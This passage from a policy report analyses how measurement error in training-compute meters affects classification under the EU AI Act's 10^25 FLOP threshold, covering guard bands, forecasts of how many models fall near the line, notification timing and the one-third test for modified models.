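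### An error budget for short jobs

Now suppose a developer fine-tunes a model in 40 separate ten-minute jobs, measured by the same meter. The meter's readings appear one interval late, the matrices have irregular sizes, and two of the jobs are missing from the records.

| Source of error | Random error | Bias before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling every 30 seconds | 27% for one job, 4.3% for all 40 | none |
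| Readings one interval late | none | −5% |
| Padding of irregular matrices | none | +5% |
| Two jobs missing from the records | none | −5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | −5% |

The 40 jobs supply 800 readings per chip, compared with 259,200 for the long training run. If the developer corrects each of the three biases to within 1%, the combined uncertainty is 4.7%, nearly all of it from sampling. A cumulative counter read at the start and end of each job would reduce this to about 1.4% by removing both the sampling error and the error from the delay.

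A 4.7% error in measuring fine-tuning compute is negligible for the original developer when fine-tuning is as small a share of the total as it was for Llama 3.1 405B. But a company that modifies another developer's model may have only fine-tuning jobs to measure.

### The decision at 10^25

Suppose a corrected total is 9×10^24 FLOP, with a standard error of 10%. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the true figure is above a threshold T is

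1 − Φ((T − y) / u)

where y is the measured total, u is its standard error in FLOP, and Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard errors. In this case u is 9×10^23, the threshold is 1.11 standard errors away, and the chance is 13%. The table gives the result for other totals and standard errors.

| Measured total (FLOP) | 2% standard error | 5% standard error | 10% standard error |
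|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0×10^24 | negligible | negligible | 0.6% |
| 9.0×10^24 | negligible | 1.3% | 13% |
| 9.5×10^24 | 0.4% | 15% | 30% |
| 9.8×10^24 | 15% | 34% | 42% |

The formula assumes that, before the measurement, every true total in this region was about equally likely. A provider that planned its run for 9×10^24 operations has further evidence that it stayed below the threshold, so it could reasonably estimate a less than 13% chance that it crossed.

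The formula also leaves out bias. If the meter misses 20% of the operations, a reading of 9×10^24 means a true total of 9×10^24 / 0.8, or 1.125×10^25, which is above the threshold. With a 2% standard error, an operator who didn't know about the bias would put the chance of exceeding the threshold at about one in 70 million. Bias can also put a reading above the threshold when the true total is below it. The uncorrected meter from the 90-day example would show 1.2×10^25 for a run with 9×10^24 model operations.

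Under the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, a reported total between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the threshold. The guidelines do not specify how often the true total should fall within the margin. If the intended rate is 95%, the standard error is about 15%, and a model with a reported total of 9×10^24 has a 23% chance of being over the threshold.

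An undercount can lead a provider to miss a required notification and face a fine. According to the European Commission, a provider that fails to notify has the duties that apply to systemic-risk models from the moment its model meets the condition, even if the mistake is discovered later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How many models will be near the line

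Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They expect the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assume that 30–40% of it goes into training models that companies release. They then divide that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. They expect 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45–148 above 10^26 (median 81) by the end of 2028.

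The medians suggest that about 84 models will fall between the two thresholds. In the historical data, models ten times as large together received 8 to 12.6 times as much compute, which implies roughly equal numbers of models in each tenfold step. If the 84 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold step, the number with compute totals between a and b is 84 · log10(b/a).

| Range around 10^25 FLOP | Expected models by the end of 2028 |
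|---|---|
| 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 (the 30% margin) | 23 |
| 9.0×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 | 7 |
| 9.8×10^24 to 1.02×10^25 | 1 or 2 |

These numbers are rough. Kumar and Manning's data cover only notable models, so smaller ones are probably undercounted, while some of the models they count will never be sold in the EU. A separate forecast by Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers may also aim for totals just under the threshold, which would put more models there than an even spread suggests.

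The Stack reported 126 uncertain cases at the 10^23 threshold. Disclosure would probably settle more of them than better meters would, because outsiders must estimate compute from what developers publish.

### Guard bands

Other fields have long had to decide whether an uncertain measurement is above a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is a guide to such decisions, written by a joint committee of standards bodies and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). Its simplest rule, "simple acceptance", compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. If the measured value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, however good the instrument.

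A guard band moves the point of decision away from the legal limit. A regulator that wants to miss very few crossings could treat a model as above the threshold once its measured total exceeds

T / (1 + 2s)

where s is the standard error as a share of the measured total. For the 10^25 threshold, this is 9.6×10^24 with a 2% standard error and 8.3×10^24 with a 10% one. A model measured below that point has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the line. With a standard error of 15%, the formula gives 7.7×10^24, the same figure as the 30% margin.

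The drawback is that the rule also catches models under the line. If models are spread evenly, as assumed above, the expected numbers of mistakes by the end of 2028 are roughly as follows.

| Standard error | Point of decision (FLOP) | Models over the line that the rule misses | Models under the line that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 8.3×10^24 | less than 0.1 | 7 |
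| 2% | 10^25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 9.6×10^24 | less than 0.1 | 1.5 |

OIML gives a manufacturing example of the same trade-off. Of every 100 resistors a machine makes, 10 are outside the permitted range. Inspection with a narrow guard band accepts only one of those 10, but it also rejects seven good resistors. For a given instrument, reducing one kind of mistake always increases the other, and only a better measurement reduces both.

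A guard band can also be set above the limit, to protect people from false accusations. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard error of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A regulator that wanted the same certainty before imposing a fine would need a reading of at least 1.07×10^25 from a meter with a 2% standard error, or 1.45×10^25 from one with a 10% error. It could use both kinds of guard band, asking for more evidence from 9.6×10^24 and imposing fines only from 1.07×10^25.

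### From operations to days

At 2×10^23 operations a day, a training run reaches the 10^25 threshold after 50 days. An error of 10% of the threshold is 10^24 operations, or five days of training. A more accurate meter lets a provider that wants to stay under the threshold train for longer. If the provider applies the guard-band formula to its own run, it has to stop at 8.3×10^24 operations with a 10% standard error but can continue to 9.6×10^24 with a 2% standard error, which is about six more days.

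The provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission of a crossing. At this speed, a meter that misses 22% of the operations would show the crossing 14 days late, so the provider would learn of it just as the notification period ended. On a faster cluster, the delay from the same percentage error is much shorter. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4×10^24 operations a day, so an error of 10% of the threshold corresponds to seven hours of training.

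For most large runs, the meter will not determine the notification date, because the two-week notification period can start as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that the provider normally knows this when the developer commits its chips to the final configuration, between a few days and two weeks before training starts (their summary gives one to three weeks). A 90-day run at 2×10^23 operations a day has a planned total of 1.8×10^25, which is above the threshold, so its provider should notify before the first meter reading.

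The running total matters more for models that developers keep updating. Under the guidelines, further development by the same provider counts towards the same model, even after release. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9.7×10^24 operations and adds 2×10^22 a week through updates. The model will cross the threshold after 15 weeks. A 2% error in the original total is 1.9×10^23 operations, which shifts the crossing date by almost ten weeks.

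### The one-third test

Under the one-third test, a company that modifies another provider's model has to compare two uncertain numbers: its own compute, M, and a third of O, the original compute. The standard error of the difference M − O/3 is

√(u_M² + (u_O/3)²)

where u_M and u_O are the standard errors of the two totals.

Suppose the modification took 3.0×10^24 FLOP, with a standard error of 5%, and the original provider reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP, with a standard error of 15%. The modification is 3.3×10^23 FLOP below the threshold of one third of the original compute, and the standard error of the difference is 5.2×10^23 FLOP, so there is a 26% chance that the company is over the threshold. If the company measured its own compute perfectly, the chance would still be 25%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the original provider's figure.

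A bias that changes both totals by the same proportion cancels out, so the ratio is still right if both meters miss 20% of the operations. But suppose the original provider calculated its total with 6PD, while the modifier reads hardware operations from chips that recompute all activations. A true ratio of 0.30 then appears as 0.40, which is above the threshold.

The fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original total can also change the result. If the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 for a company that knows this and about 3.3×10^24 for one that uses the fallback. A modification of 5×10^24 would exceed only the fallback threshold, however accurately the company measured it.

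A threshold tied to the largest training run would have a similar problem. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, and Kumar and Manning expect 14–16 models a year to be within that factor of ten. If the developer of the largest run overstated its compute by 10%, the threshold would be 10% too high for every other developer.

### What a rule could specify

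A rule more detailed than the EU guidelines could borrow from general standards for measurement. iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods* summarises one that asks for an unambiguous description of the quantity, a validated procedure and a stated uncertainty that covers all sources of variation, including sampling. For compute, the rule could specify:

- Quantity: model operations, with recomputation, padding and repeated steps deducted
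- Counter: a running total of active tensor cycles for each number format, or gap-free averages of activity with the mean clock for the same window until such totals are available
- Interval: readings at the start and end of every job, and in between at least as often as the chip starts a new averaging window
- Missing data: blanks instead of zeros, with the total calculated for both idle and fully busy chips during the gaps
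- Calibration: test multiplications with a known number of operations, on each type of chip and in each format, repeated after software updates
- Precision: a maximum standard error for any total near a threshold
- Uncertainty statement: the random error, every correction and the uncertainty left in each

A starting point for the precision requirement is an example from legal metrology, OIML's check of a measuring instrument, in which two standard errors of the test may not exceed a third of the instrument's permitted error. With the 30% margin as the permitted error, an auditor checking a provider's report would need a standard error of 5% or less. The uncertainty left in the corrected 90-day budget is half that limit.

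The rule would not have to require this precision from every provider. The standard that iTeh summarises allows a two-stage test, in which a second measurement follows the first to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. Providers could start with a simple estimate with a standard error of 15%. Under the forecast above, about 23 models would then be too close to 10^25 to classify by the end of 2028. If the providers of those models then measured to within 2.5%, about four models would still be undecided.

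Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, and combine them by taking the square root of their product. If the two differ by a factor of 1.4, the combined estimate is within a factor of 1.18 of each. This is a sensible compromise when nobody knows which estimate is wrong, but when the cause of the gap is known, it is better to correct for it. For example, if the whole gap comes from recomputation, the parameter-based estimate is right and the combined one is 18% too high.

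Rounding to two significant figures also limits a report's precision, since "1.0×10^25" could mean anything from 9.95×10^24 to 1.05×10^25. Reporting a third figure would narrow that range with no extra effort.

### How much precision is worth

Erben and colleagues see little need for precision. They argue that even overestimating by a factor of two would only turn a run of 2×10^25 into one of 4×10^25, while thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. They would also raise the EU threshold to 10^26, a change far larger than any likely metering error. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a 10% error equals only about three weeks of growth. It would be hard to claim that models just above the threshold are riskier than those just below it.

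The AI Act also has ways to correct a poor classification. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. But the duties continue while the Commission considers that argument. The Commission also says it will take into account how far the compute total exceeds the threshold, so the size of the total still matters after a model has crossed it.

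Erben and colleagues' example is also convenient because both totals are above 10^25. Doubling a total of 9×10^24 would move a provider over the threshold and give it a full set of duties it would not otherwise have. A speed limit is a rough proxy for danger too, since the risk of a crash does not jump at 100 km/h, but police still need accurate radar because a driver may contest the ticket in court.

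The case for a reproducible measurement is convincing, but it supports clearer definitions more than faster sampling. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a more detailed one, and the guidelines permit either. The guidelines also seem to let providers choose whether to include recomputation, so two providers with identical runs could truthfully report 8×10^24 and 1.07×10^25 FLOP, and only the second would have to notify.
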